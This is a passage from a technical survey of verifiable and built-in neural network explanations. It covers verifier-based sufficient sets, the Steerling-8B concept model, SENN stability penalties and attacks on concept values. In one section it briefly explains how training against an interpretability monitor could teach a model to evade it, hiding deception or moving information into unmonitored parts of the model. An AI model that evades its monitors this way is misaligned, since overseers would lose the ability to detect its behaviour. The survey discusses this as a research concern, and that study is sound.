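Training rewards the network for naming sufficient sets, but it does not prove that the set for a new input suffices. On CIFAR-10, almost one set in ten failed the researchers' own test, and a user cannot tell from a single explanation whether it is one of them. Passing the test does not prove sufficiency either, because a stronger attack might have found a z that changes the prediction.

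A neural network verifier can prove that a set of inputs suffices for a prediction. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a small network whose three inputs are 0, 1 and 1. They fix the second and third inputs at 1 and let the first take any value from 0 to 1. A hidden unit that computes 2x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ then has a value between 3 and 5. Computing such ranges layer by layer shows that the predicted class scores between 46 and 55 and the other class between 15 and 22. These ranges don't overlap, so the two fixed inputs are a sufficient reason for the prediction. If the ranges did overlap, the result would be inconclusive, because the extreme values might never occur together.

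The standard procedure for finding a small sufficient set starts with every feature fixed and tries freeing them one at a time. A feature stays free only if the verifier proves that the features still fixed suffice for the prediction. If the verifier always reaches an answer, the resulting set is subset-minimal, but it depends on the order in which features are tried. For the refused loan applicant, a search that frees the bankruptcy first ends with late payments and high debt, and misses the smaller set.

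Each check is an NP-complete problem, and an image may need hundreds of them. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* speeds up the checks by merging similar neurons into a smaller network whose output ranges enclose those of the original, so a proof for the small network also holds for the large one. If the proof fails, the method splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. It took an average of about 2 minutes per image on MNIST, 20 minutes on CIFAR-10 and nearly 3 hours on GTSRB, a set of traffic signs. All the sets it found were provably sufficient, compared with at most 25% of those found by Anchors or SIS on any of the three datasets. This suggests that the sampling used by Anchors and SIS does little to guarantee sufficiency.

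### Larger networks

In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) measured how the computation required grows with the size of the network. The table shows their results for MNIST images, using their own faster search algorithm.

| Nonlinear units in the network (approximate) | ε | Pixels in the explanation (of 784) | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
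| 20 | 0.1 | 71 | 21 seconds |
| 100 | 0.2 | 83 | 48 seconds |
| 25,000 | 0.25 | 248 | 45 minutes |
| 230,000 | 0.25 | 452 | 4 hours |

On CIFAR-10, explaining one image took over 7 hours for the largest network. The explanations for the two larger networks may also include unnecessary pixels, because the procedure keeps a pixel whenever the verifier reaches its limit of 60 seconds per check. All 452 pixels in the last row were kept for this reason. That set is provably sufficient, but the search found no evidence that any particular pixel in it is needed.

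De Palma and colleagues therefore propose letting the undecided pixels vary too during the rest of the search, which makes it easier to find changes that alter the prediction. For the largest MNIST network, this took about 74 minutes and produced an explanation with 207 pixels for which the verifier had found such a change and 249 undecided ones. The proof of sufficiency still requires both groups to stay fixed.

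A method that needs less computation uses only bounds instead of exact answers. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) computes a guaranteed lead for the predicted class over each rival, and the most by which each feature could reduce it. Suppose the leads over two rivals are 10 and 20 points, and three features could reduce the first lead by 2, 7 and 3 points and the second by 8, 4 and 3. Letting the first and third features vary reduces the leads by at most 5 and 11 points, so the predicted class stays ahead. Letting the second vary as well could reduce the first lead by 12 points, so that feature stays in the explanation.

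Adding up the losses matters because removing several features can change the prediction even when removing any one of them would not. Our loan applicant is still refused if we remove either the bankruptcy or the late payments, but not if we remove both.

FAME took under 10 seconds on small MNIST and traffic-sign networks, and on one of them it was 25 times as fast as an exact method. On a small residual network for CIFAR-10, where exact methods ran out of time or memory, it took about 32 minutes. However, it freed only 241 to 476 of the 1,024 pixels on average, depending on the configuration, even though ε was less than 1% of the brightness range. Loose bounds make the explanations larger than necessary, and this problem gets worse in deeper networks.

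### Making the proof easier

Another option is to choose a network that suits the proof. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, consider additive networks, the design behind CoxNAM:

f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ),

where fᵢ is the small network for feature i. Because the features don't interact, the worst case for several of them is the sum of their separate worst cases. Suppose that the score is 6.5 points above the decision threshold, and that four features could lower it by at most 1, 2, 3 and 4 points. Freeing the first three costs at most 6 points, so the fourth alone is a sufficient reason, and none of the others would be. A search that freed the fourth feature first could get stuck with two features in the explanation.

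The method verifies each small network separately, sorts the features by their worst case, and then uses binary search to find how many it can free. The search takes a number of checks logarithmic in n, and the resulting set is provably the smallest. Bounds are also safer than the usual way of interpreting these models, which is to read the plotted curve of each fᵢ, because the points chosen for a plot can miss a narrow dip.

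Like CoxNAM, this approach is less accurate when features interact. The same shortcut does not work for SENN's weighted sum, because each of its weights can depend on every feature.

A verifier could also check the sets that SST produces. SST produces a set immediately, so proving it sufficient would take one check instead of hundreds. But even one check may take too long on a large network. The verifier that De Palma and colleagues used ran out of time on a network with seven layers, and the ResNet-50 that Bassan, Eliav and Gur trained on ImageNet has 50.

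Training can also include certified bounds. In *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022) compute a guaranteed limit on how much a gradient explanation can change within a small region around the input. They do this by carrying ranges of values forward through the network and then back through the gradient calculation. This takes about as much computation as four forward passes, and training can penalise the limit directly. On a toy dataset with two features, enlarging the region made the network increasingly linear, until it became a linear classifier.

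## A language model whose predictions are sums of concept contributions

Bassan, Eliav and Gur train for one condition, sufficiency, whereas Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs set out five conditions and trained a language model to meet them. The model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters and came out in February 2026. Like any language model, it gives each token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Unusually, each logit is a sum of contributions from concepts, such as "Risk and Danger", plus a remainder.

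### The concept module

At each position in the text, the transformer produces a hidden state h, a list of 4,096 numbers. The output layer has a list of the same length, W_y, for every token y, and an ordinary model's logit for y is hᵀW_y. In Steerling-8B, a concept module between the transformer and the output layer first rewrites h as a sum of three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε.

The first part, k̂, comes from 33,732 labelled concepts, which had names before training began. A small network computes a value kᵢ between 0 and 1 for each concept, and each has a direction Kᵢ, a learned list of 4,096 numbers. k̂ is the sum of the products kᵢKᵢ. The second part, û, has the same form but comes from 101,196 discovered concepts, which the model learned without labels. At each position, the two sums include only the 32 labelled and 128 discovered concepts with the highest values. The residual ε is what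 the other two parts leave over.

The output layer only multiplies and adds, so the logit splits in the same way:

ℓ_y = Σ kᵢ(KᵢᵀW_y) + Σ uⱼ(UⱼᵀW_y) + εᵀW_y.

This resembles SENN's weighted sum, with kᵢ as the concept value and KᵢᵀW_y as the relevance score. But the relevance scores here are fixed after training, as in Q-SENN, so the text affects the logit only through the concept values and the residual.

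Suppose that hidden states had just two numbers, and that a model has read "The applicant has missed three" and must choose between "payments" and "meetings". The hidden state is (6, 5). A labelled concept, "loan repayment", has the value 0.8 and the direction (5, 2.5), so it supplies (4, 2). A discovered concept that seems to mark plural nouns has the value 0.5 and the direction (2, 4), so it supplies (1, 2). That leaves a residual of (1, 1). If the output layer has (2, 1) for "payments" and (0, 2) for "meetings", the logits are:

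| | "payments" | "meetings" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment (labelled) | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Plural nouns (discovered) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Residual | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Logit | 17 | 10 | 7 |

Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so the last column is the most useful. The plural-noun concept adds 4 points to "payments" without favouring it over "meetings". If we set only the repayment value to zero, the logits fall to 7 for "payments" and 6 for "meetings", matching the table, and "payments" is still more likely than "meetings".

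### Five conditions

Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable if its training procedure produces models that meet five conditions. The designer has to specify which explanation and which kinds of change the conditions apply to, and set the two thresholds, ξ and ζ.

| Condition | Requirement | What serves it in Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The variables in the explanation take part in computing the output | The position of the concept module |
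| Agreement | The explanation predicts the change in a logit to within ξ | The linear output layer |
| Validity | Training covered the kinds of change in question | Masked tokens in the training text; limits on edits to concept values |
| Interpretation | Each label accurately describes what its variable encodes | Concept labels on the training text, and a loss that ties concept values to them |
| Coverage | The concepts account for at least a fraction ζ of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest | Losses and dropout that discourage use of the residual |

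Nativeness alone is the first view's argument, that the explanation belongs to the calculation. The other four conditions respond to objections that sceptics raise. Agreement, for instance, requires

|Δℓ_y − Δ̂ℓ_y| ≤ ξ,

where Δℓ_y is the actual change in the logit and Δ̂ℓ_y is the change that someone computes from the explanation beforehand. Removing the repayment concept changes the logit for "payments" by −10 on both counts, so ξ can be zero.

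Interpretation took the most preparation, because no existing list of concepts was broad enough to label a language model's training text. Madsen and colleagues split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages and had Mistral-Small, an existing language model, write descriptive tags for each, which produced 14 million different tags. They grouped the tags into 80,000 clusters, discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones, had Mistral-Small name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. They also added 126 labels of their own for tone, demographic references and subjects relevant to AI alignment. A smaller network then labelled about 11 billion passages.

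These labels are approximate. When Mistral-Small rated how strongly the labelled concepts were present in new passages, the average was 2.94 on a scale where 2 means weakly present and 3 moderately present. The labels also say only that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage. The concept loss therefore combines the concept's values at all the passage's tokens into one probability,

1 − (1 − k at token 1)(1 − k at token 2) …,

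and compares this with the label. Values of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 at three tokens give 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.6.

For coverage, one loss trains the discovered concepts to reproduce what the labelled concepts miss, and another penalises correlation between k̂ and û. During training, dropout randomly removes part of the residual to reduce the model's reliance on it.

### Making a missing word familiar

The condition of validity matters most for explanations in terms of the prompt. Removing a word and measuring how far the logit falls may reveal little about how much the word mattered, because gaps in text are as unfamiliar to an ordinary language model as masked images are to an ordinary classifier.

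Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. During training, it learns to fill in a random share of the tokens, which are hidden behind a mask token. It generates text the same way, filling in one block of 64 positions at a time. The model therefore learns that a mask means nothing is known about that position, so replacing a word with a mask produces the kind of input the model was trained on.

In practice, Madsen and colleagues compute their scores with Integrated Gradients rather than by replacing words. This method averages the logit's slopes at points on a straight line from the mask's internal representation to the word's. They write that the model trained on the states along this path, but in training each position holds either the mask or a real token, never a blend of the two. Masking one word at a time would meet their own condition better.

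The model also retrieves training passages that resemble its output. Madsen and colleagues state that this measures similarity, not influence, so a retrieved passage may not have affected what the model wrote.

### What the module costs

To measure how much the concept module reduces accuracy, Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without it, using both the diffusion design and the usual design that predicts the next token. They trained each of the four types at four compute budgets, with four to six model sizes per budget. They conclude that the module adds a small, roughly constant amount to the loss that does not grow with scale.

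The runs support this, but only over a narrow range of compute. They used between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3.1 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50, although the paper describes the range as three orders of magnitude. Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much compute as the largest run, and the comparison includes no model of that size without the module. The fitted curves are also hard to extrapolate. Loss fell faster with compute in the models that had the module, which Madsen and colleagues attribute to the smallest ones being overloaded with concepts. In a model with a 10-million-parameter transformer, the module accounts for 89% of the parameters.

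That share falls to about 4% in Steerling-8B and would be under 1% in the largest models. The curve fitted to small models predicted Steerling-8B's loss fairly well, giving 2.61 when the actual loss was 2.72.

Madsen and colleagues also compared the finished model with open models of similar size on seven benchmarks covering common sense, knowledge and mathematics.

| Model | Training compute (Steerling-8B = 1) | Average score |
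|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 |

They say Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of these models on average and ahead of those trained with comparable compute. The 10% figure is about right, but LLaDA, also a diffusion model, scored ten points higher with about twice the compute. The models also differ in their training data, so the table can't isolate the module's effect. It does show that a model with the module can perform as well as ordinary models from 2023, which no earlier network with built-in concepts had come close to doing at this scale.

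### How much of a prediction the concepts carry

Madsen and colleagues measure coverage as

(|k̂ᵀW_y| + |ûᵀW_y|) / (|k̂ᵀW_y| + |ûᵀW_y| + |εᵀW_y|).

In the example with "payments" this is 14/17, or 82%. For Steerling-8B the average was 87.6%, which leaves 12.4% for the residual. The reported average is not split between labelled and discovered concepts, which matters because only the labelled ones had a meaning before training. If the discovered concepts accounted for most of the 87.6%, the labelled ones would explain little of a typical prediction.

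The formula can also understate the residual's importance because it ignores signs. If the labelled concepts contribute +10, the discovered ones −9 and the residual +1, the logit is 2. The residual supplies half of that, but coverage is 19/20, or 95%.

A more basic difficulty is that the residual makes up any difference between the concepts' total and h. If the small network had given "loan repayment" a value of 0.4 instead of 0.8, the concept's contribution to "payments" would be 5 instead of 10, the residual's would be 8 instead of 3, and the logit would still be 17. The output layer receives the same h as in an ordinary transformer, whatever the concept values are. The exact sum is therefore not evidence that 0.8 is the right value, which is the non-uniqueness problem again. The test that changes a concept gives exact agreement only because it holds the residual at its old value.

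Removing the residual is the informative test, because the output then depends on the concept values alone. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the post that announced the model, reports that this had only a small effect on several benchmark tasks. This is good evidence that the concepts together carry most of the information those tasks need.

Removing the residual entirely is harder. In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) described an earlier version of the module that passed on only k̂ + û, and reported accuracy almost equal to ordinary models'. But when Madsen and colleagues trained a smaller model without a residual, its loss was clearly higher throughout training, and its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%.

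One likely reason is that the later module saves memory by building all its discovered concepts from the same 256 directions, which limits û to a small part of the space that h occupies. Without this shortcut, coverage in the smaller model rose from about 80% to 90%.

### Whether the labels are right

Madsen and colleagues tested the labels on people in two stages. For each of 100 concepts, they listed the words that were unusually frequent in passages with that label. Nine people who did not see the labels tried to name each list and rated whether it formed a recognisable concept. They rated the lists recognisable in 55% of responses, borderline in 27% and incoherent in 17%.

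For 34 of the concepts, eight people then rated how well several candidate names fitted the words, without knowing where the names came from. On a five-point scale, the library's labels averaged 3.98, and names that other participants had written from the same words averaged 3.50. Labels borrowed from similar concepts averaged 2.72 or less.

However, the study covered passages that the labelling network had tagged, not Steerling-8B's own variables, which the interpretation condition is about. The evidence on those variables comes from Mistral-Small, a language model that rated how well each concept's label matched the tokens that the concept's direction raises most. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5, where 4 means that most of the tokens fit. Mistral-Small had also written the labels, so human raters would need to repeat the test.

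The discovered concepts, which make up three quarters of all the concepts, have no labels until someone reads their top tokens after training and names them. These names are post-hoc interpretations, like "diagonal strokes" in SENN. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) gives examples such as British spelling, typing errors and the word "you" in six languages. On a coherence score computed from the model's representations, the discovered concepts centred on about 0.20 to 0.30 and the labelled ones on 0.35 to 0.45, though the two groups overlapped substantially.

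### Concept leakage

A sensible label can be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues, citing Mahinpei and colleagues (2021), treat concept leakage as a failure of interpretation that can occur even when nativeness, agreement and validity all hold. Their example is a "sports" variable that also encodes gender. Suppose its value is 0.8 in reports on men's matches and 0.6 in reports on women's, and its relevance score for the token "he" is 5. It contributes 4 points to "he" in the first case and 3 in the second. Both numbers are exact, and setting the value to zero has exactly the predicted effect. But a reader who sees "sports: 4" will not suspect that the variable also encodes gender and so affects the choice of pronoun.

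Training on the ordinary language-modelling loss encourages leakage, because any information in the concept values that helps to predict the text lowers the loss. The concept loss constrains these values only loosely. If one token in a passage about sport has a value of 0.99 for the sport concept, the combined probability is at least 0.99 whatever the values at the other tokens, so those values are almost free to encode something else.

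During the main training run, Madsen and colleagues countered this by replacing the model's own values with the true labels at least half the time. In an experiment on a smaller model, gradually stopping the replacement did not affect accuracy, but the match between concept directions and labels stalled at about 2.6 out of 5 instead of rising to 3.7. For Steerling-8B, they phased out the replacement only in a second, shorter training stage, and the match did not deteriorate.

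None of this measures leakage directly. The correlation penalty compares the labelled concepts as a group with the discovered ones, so it can't detect information about gender in the "sports" concept. A direct test would check, across many passages about sport, whether the "sports" values alone reveal the players' gender.

### Topics and reasons

The decomposition starts after the transformer's 32 layers, so the concept module does not explain how those layers compute the hidden state from which the concept values come. In one of Madsen and colleagues' examples, a user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock, and the model advises spreading the risk. The concepts with the largest contributions are "Risk and Danger", "Investing and Capital Markets" and "Retail Speculative Trading".

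These describe the subject of the answer, which the user can already see. An answer recommending the single stock would probably involve much the same topics, so the list doesn't explain why the model advised against it. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that their library consists mostly of topics and don't claim that the whole model is understandable.

Ismail and colleagues suggest tracing each concept value back to the words of the prompt with Integrated Gradients. This would show, for example, whether "all" or "one stock" raised the value of "Risk and Danger". But this method only estimates each word's contribution, so the full chain from prompt to answer is no longer exact.

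### Steering a longer text

Changing a concept's value has an exactly known effect on the next token's logits, but controlling the model's writing this way is harder because each token affects those that follow. In the loan example, removing the repayment concept leaves "payments" just ahead of "meetings", 7 to 6. A slightly larger change would select "meetings", and the model would then continue a different sentence with new hidden states and concept values, which the original explanation does not cover.

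Madsen and colleagues tested how well they could steer longer texts towards 72 randomly chosen concepts. To steer towards a concept, they added its direction to the hidden states in several layers of the transformer, before the concept module. Mistral-Small rated the resulting 128-token texts from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for quality. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings, which is low if either one is low.

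| | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering after the main training run | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering after the second training stage | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering brings out the concept more strongly than a prompt does, but it lowers the quality of the writing. The final model's combined score with steering only equals the earlier version's score with a prompt, and the final model would probably follow prompts better too.

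After the main run, the split of each logit was already exact and coverage was 85%, but steering was unreliable. Roughly a third of concepts, mainly less frequent ones, never became active, however strongly the researchers pushed them. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the model never having encountered such changes in training, so their own validity condition failed. In the second stage, they added short phases that trained the model to respond to steering. In a separate comparison, these phases raised the combined score from 1.09 to 1.19, mostly by improving quality.

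Suppressing a concept can also raise the logits of unrelated tokens. Subtracting the direction of a concept for academic and commercial publishing from the output lowered the logits of tokens such as "ISBN" and "Penguin", but raised those of "problem" and "breakpoints", which the concept had been lowering. Madsen and colleagues now subtract only the positive contributions, which works better. But the label "publishing" describes only the tokens whose logits the concept raises, and half of the concept's effect on the logits can be unrelated to its name.

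### The objection to training on concept labels

In *simulus shortform* on the forum LessWrong, simulus called Steerling-8B an obvious case of "The Most Forbidden Technique". Writers on AI safety use this name for training a model on the output of the tool meant to inspect it. For example, a model penalised whenever a monitor detects deception may learn to deceive in ways that the monitor misses. simulus worries that training on concept labels could likewise make a model look interpretable while the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions.

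Removing the residual has only a small effect on the model's accuracy, which is evidence that the model relies on the concepts for its predictions. If it didn't, its accuracy should have collapsed. This is stronger evidence than the usual argument that the concepts must have an effect because their contributions are part of every logit, since the residual can compensate for any concept values.

The best reply to this objection is that the training creates no pressure to hide concepts. A model learns to evade a monitor when it is penalized for being detected, but the concept loss rewards the model for reporting any concept present in the text, whether that is "sports" or something undesirable. This reply doesn't rule out leakage, which can occur without such pressure, and it depends on how developers use the concepts later. Madsen and colleagues suggest that future training could reward a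 model according to which concepts it uses to decide. Rewarding low values of an undesirable concept would create the pressure that the objection describes, and the model could respond by moving the same information into other concepts or the residual.

Outsiders can test much of this because the model's weights are public. Morishige's *Can You See What's Inside?* describes running the model on a DGX Spark, a small desktop computer. Outsiders could check for leakage, measure the separate shares of labelled and discovered concepts, and have people judge the concept directions. Repeating the comparison of models with and without the module would be harder, because Guide Labs' release did not include the training code.

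## Are built-in explanations stable and locally correct?

Steerling-8B uses the same relevance scores for every text, but SENN computes new ones for every input. A loan applicant can read SENN's relevance scores as coefficients only if they are stable and locally correct. Stable scores are nearly identical for nearly identical applicants. Locally correct scores predict how a small change to the input would change the model's output. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola designed their training penalty to give the relevance scores both properties.

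### The local Lipschitz estimate

To measure stability, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola search for the worst case near an input x:

L̂(x) = max ‖θ(x) − θ(x′)‖ / ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖, over all x′ within a distance ε of x.

The ratio compares how much the weights θ change with how much the concept values h change, which gives an estimate of L in condition P3 for one input. For other explanation methods, the method's scores replace θ and the raw input replaces h. Where small continuous changes make no sense, the search covers only real examples from the dataset. One pair of examples in the COMPAS data differed only in whether the person was African American, and the penalty made their explanations more consistent.

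SENN had by far the lowest estimates. For one handwritten 7 on Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's poster, the estimate was 0.01 for SENN, between 0.91 and 1.45 for four gradient-based methods, 1.66 for occlusion (which covers parts of the image), and 6.23 for LIME.

These numbers are in different units, because SENN's score divides by the change in concepts and the others divide by the change in pixels. If we multiply every concept value by 100 and divide every weight by 100, all contributions and predictions stay the same. But the weights now change a hundredth as much and the concepts a hundred times as much, so SENN's estimate falls from 0.01 to 0.000001. Unstable concepts also improve the score, because a large jump in h makes the ratio smaller.

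The results on tabular data, some of it medical, are better evidence. The concepts were the raw features, so every method had the same denominator, and SENN still did much better than LIME and SHAP. The comparison with SHAP is still uneven because SHAP reports contributions, which change with the input even in a linear model. LIME and SHAP also used only 100 random samples per explanation, so some of their instability may be sampling noise. On the other hand, the search for the largest change in explanation was probably weaker for the other methods. The researchers could use gradients to search for SENN's worst case, but they tried only 40 inputs for LIME and 200 for the rest, so they may have missed even larger changes.

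*A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (2026) compares two explanations by their cosine similarity, which ignores their overall size and so avoids the problem of units. On a dataset of phishing websites, an attack that left the predicted label unchanged altered the self-explaining network's explanations less than it altered LIME's.

### What the penalty controls

When the output is a plain sum, SENN's penalty equals ‖h(x)ᵀJ_θ(x)‖, the part of the slope that comes from changes in the weights. For each input feature xⱼ, it pushes this sum towards zero:

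h₁ ∂θ₁/∂xⱼ + … + hₖ ∂θₖ/∂xⱼ.

The sum is zero if no weight changes, but it is also zero if the changes cancel. Take a single input x, two concepts that always equal 1, and the weights θ(x) = (sin 1000x, 5 − sin 1000x):

| x | First weight | Second weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.00157 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.00471 | −1 | 6 | 5 |

The output is 5 and the penalty is zero everywhere. The weights are locally correct, since they imply that changing x has no effect on the output. But the first concept counts in favour of the output at one point and against it at another point 0.003 away. The weights change while the concepts do not, so the Lipschitz estimate is infinite and P3 fails. The penalty is therefore a weaker condition than the one it replaces.

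This can also happen when the concepts vary. Suppose a lender's network has one concept for the debt an applicant declares and another for the debt on the bank's records, and both always equal x. With the same weights, the output is 5x and the penalty is still zero. The weights correctly show that one more unit of debt adds 5 points, but the split of those points between the two concepts is arbitrary and changes constantly. The penalty is unaffected by changes in the weights that cancel out in the sum.

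The penalty can also be high when the weights are fairly stable. If a network computes x² as the weight x times the input x, the weight changes at the same rate everywhere, but the penalty is 3 at x = 3 and 100 at x = 100.

Later descriptions often miss this distinction. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) calls the penalty "SENN-instability" and takes a higher value to mean less stable coefficients. *C-SENN* (2022), which introduces a variant of SENN, also says the penalty represents the stability of θ. *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability (HILL 2019 Version)* (2019), however, notes that SENN optimises stability only indirectly.

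Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2021) say in *Interpretable Models for Granger Causality Using Self-explaining Neural Networks* that the penalty encourages the network to be locally linear. This description is closer, but even a penalty of zero does not guarantee linearity. For the function √(x₁² + x₂²), the slopes multiplied by the inputs add up exactly to the output, so a network can use the slopes as its weights and have a penalty of zero everywhere except at the origin, where the slopes are undefined. The weights are (1, 0) at (0.01, 0) and (0, 1) at (0, 0.01). Unlike the weights in the sine example, which change for no reason, these change quickly because the function's slopes do.

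In practice, the penalty seems to make weights more stable. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that without it, slight changes to one handwritten digit produced highly variable and sometimes contradictory explanations. A penalty with λ = 0.0002 made the explanations steadier. A likely reason is that making all the weights change more slowly is an easy way to reduce the sum, and nothing in the loss favors large changes that cancel exactly.

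Marcinkevičs and Vogt train a network to predict several time series from past values, and use its weights to infer which series influence which others. Instead of using SENN's penalty, they directly penalise the average squared change in the weights from one time step to the next, so changes count in full even if their effects on the output cancel out. If this penalty reached zero, the model would behave like an ordinary linear one on the training data.

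Slowly changing weights also limit errors in local correctness, because ‖hᵀJ_θ‖ is at most the size of h times the size of J_θ. Controlling J_θ therefore helps with both stability and local correctness, while controlling only the product hᵀJ_θ ensures just local correctness. Marcinkevičs and Vogt's penalty covers only changes along the observed series, so it doesn't limit J_θ in every direction. Keeping the weights slow to change also makes the network less flexible. With the raw features as concepts, such a network cannot accurately represent √(x₁² + x₂²) near the origin.

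### How small is a small change?

Even weights that match the slopes exactly may predict only the effect of tiny changes. *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* argues that an explanation based on the slope at one point often differs considerably from one fitted to a whole neighbourhood, and is harder to use. For example, f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x) has a slope of 11 at x = 0, so a user would expect increasing x by 0.1 to add 1.1 to the output. It adds about 0.095. A line fitted to the whole interval would have a slope of roughly 1 and predict the change much better.

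This matters for the lender because late payments come in whole numbers. Applicants want to know what effect one fewer late payment would have, but SENN's penalty constrains only the slope at the training inputs.

There is less evidence on local correctness than on stability. In *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation*, researchers at Ericsson used SENN to decide which base stations each phone should connect to, with 13 raw measurements as the concepts. They derived an average importance for each measurement from its contributions. These averages correlated strongly with the gradient times the input, as expected if the weights are close to the slopes. The correlation with GradSHAP, which also uses slopes at points further from the input, was weak at best. These results are only mild support for local correctness, because averages can hide errors in individual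 decisions.

With a light penalty (λ = 0.001), the Ericsson network earned an average return of 1.805, compared with 1.803 for an ordinary network and 1.428 for the best conventional rule. The return fell as the penalty grew. The researchers present this drop as a trade-off with stability, but the Lipschitz constant they define has the output f in the numerator instead of the weights θ, so it measures how fast the decision scores change. By that measure, a linear model with large coefficients would look unstable even though its explanation never changes.

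### Attacks on the concept values

A SENN explanation consists of concept values and weights. P3 limits how far the weights can move relative to the concepts, but it doesn't limit the concepts, so if the concepts jump, the weights can jump too. *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models* (Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash, 2019) showed that this gap is easy to exploit.

They trained a SENN with 12 concepts on handwritten digits. For an image x of one digit and a target image x_t of another, they searched for an altered image x′ that minimised

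‖h(x′) − h(x_t)‖ + λ × (classification loss for the original digit).

The first term pulls the concept values towards the target's, and the second keeps the label the same. Each pixel's brightness, which normally runs from 0 to 1, could change by up to 0.3. A person may well notice such a change but can still read the digit.

In the main example, the network still classified an altered 9 as a 9 and the weights barely changed, but the concept values moved close to those of a 2. The attack also worked across the test set. An altered image's concept values were typically closer to those of some image of a different digit than an unaltered image's were to those of its closest match of the same digit. This was true even though the attack could choose from only 100 target images, while the same-digit match came from the whole test set.

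Zheng and colleagues expected the weights to respond as if the network had seen a 2, and they left open why this didn't happen. A likely reason is that SENN computes the weights from the pixels, not from the concept values. Suppose there are two concepts, and the weights for an image of a 9 are (5, 4) for the class "9" and (1, 1) for the class "2". With concept values of (0.9, 0.1), the scores are 4.9 and 1. If an attack changes the concept values to (0.1, 0.9), which are typical of a 2, the scores become 4.1 and 1, so the label is still "9". A real 2 with the same concept values gets the label "2" only because its weights are different.

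If something like this happened in the experiment, most of the information that distinguished the 9 from the 2 was in the weights, and the concepts, which are supposed to be the understandable part, contributed little to the decision. The Lipschitz estimate would not reveal this problem, because the concepts change a lot between the original and the altered 9 while the weights barely change. The ratio of weight change to concept change is therefore close to zero, which counts as excellent stability.

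Zheng and colleagues found the same weakness in PrototypeDL, a network that compares each image with 15 learned prototypes. Its concepts are the distances to the prototypes, and it combines them using the same weights for every image, so its Lipschitz estimate is exactly zero. The table shows some of the distances for one image of a 2 that the network classified correctly both before and after the attack.

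| Distance to | Original image | Altered image |
|---|---|---|
| First prototype of a 2 | 0.23 | 1.29 |
| Second prototype of a 2 | 0.34 | 1.12 |
| Closest prototype of a 0 | 1.10 | 0.94 |
| Prototype of a 1 | 1.60 | 1.00 |

After the attack, the closest prototype was a 0. Before the attack, nearly all test images were closer to the prototypes of their own digit than to those of any other digit, but afterwards the distances to same-digit and other-digit prototypes had almost the same distribution.

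### Unfaithful, or faithful to a changed calculation?

The attacks show that the explanations are unstable, but this does not make them unfaithful. The concept values for the altered 9 are the values the network used, and the contributions still add up to the output. PrototypeDL's weights are also the exact slopes of its output with respect to its distances. The altered pixels changed the calculation, so an explanation that still showed the original distances would have been inaccurate.

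The distance is correct, but users' interpretation of the concept is wrong for this image, which breaks SENN's condition P4. Users take a short distance to mean that the image looks like the prototype, and the altered 2 does not look like a 0. In medicine, a concept named "irregular border" could have a high value for a mole with a smooth border. The explanation would then describe the network accurately but mislead the doctor about the patient.

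The PrototypeDL example also shows that people can misread a faithful explanation. The network chooses a digit using a weighted sum of all 15 distances, so it can choose "2" even when the closest prototype is a 0. Someone looking at the original distances would naturally conclude that it chooses the digit of the closest prototype.

The same defence applies to some post-hoc explanations. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, review many attacks that change an explanation but not the prediction. They note that the first such attack on gradient explanations succeeded fundamentally because the neural network was vulnerable. An exact gradient that changes under attack is still accurate, because the slope itself has changed. It would be inconsistent to treat such attacks as evidence that gradient explanations are unfaithful but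 excuse SENN for the same behaviour.

Instability is a practical problem even when each explanation is accurate. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) points out that users may expect a prediction to have a single explanation, so a few unstable explanations can make users doubt all explanations.

### The Amsterdam replication

In 2020, four graduate students in Amsterdam rebuilt SENN from scratch. Their review, *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, reports accuracy close to the original, and its repository lists 98.9% on MNIST and 80.9% on COMPAS. The students also found that a stronger penalty lowered accuracy significantly more than in the original paper, which suggests that making explanations stable and locally correct reduces accuracy more than it first seemed.

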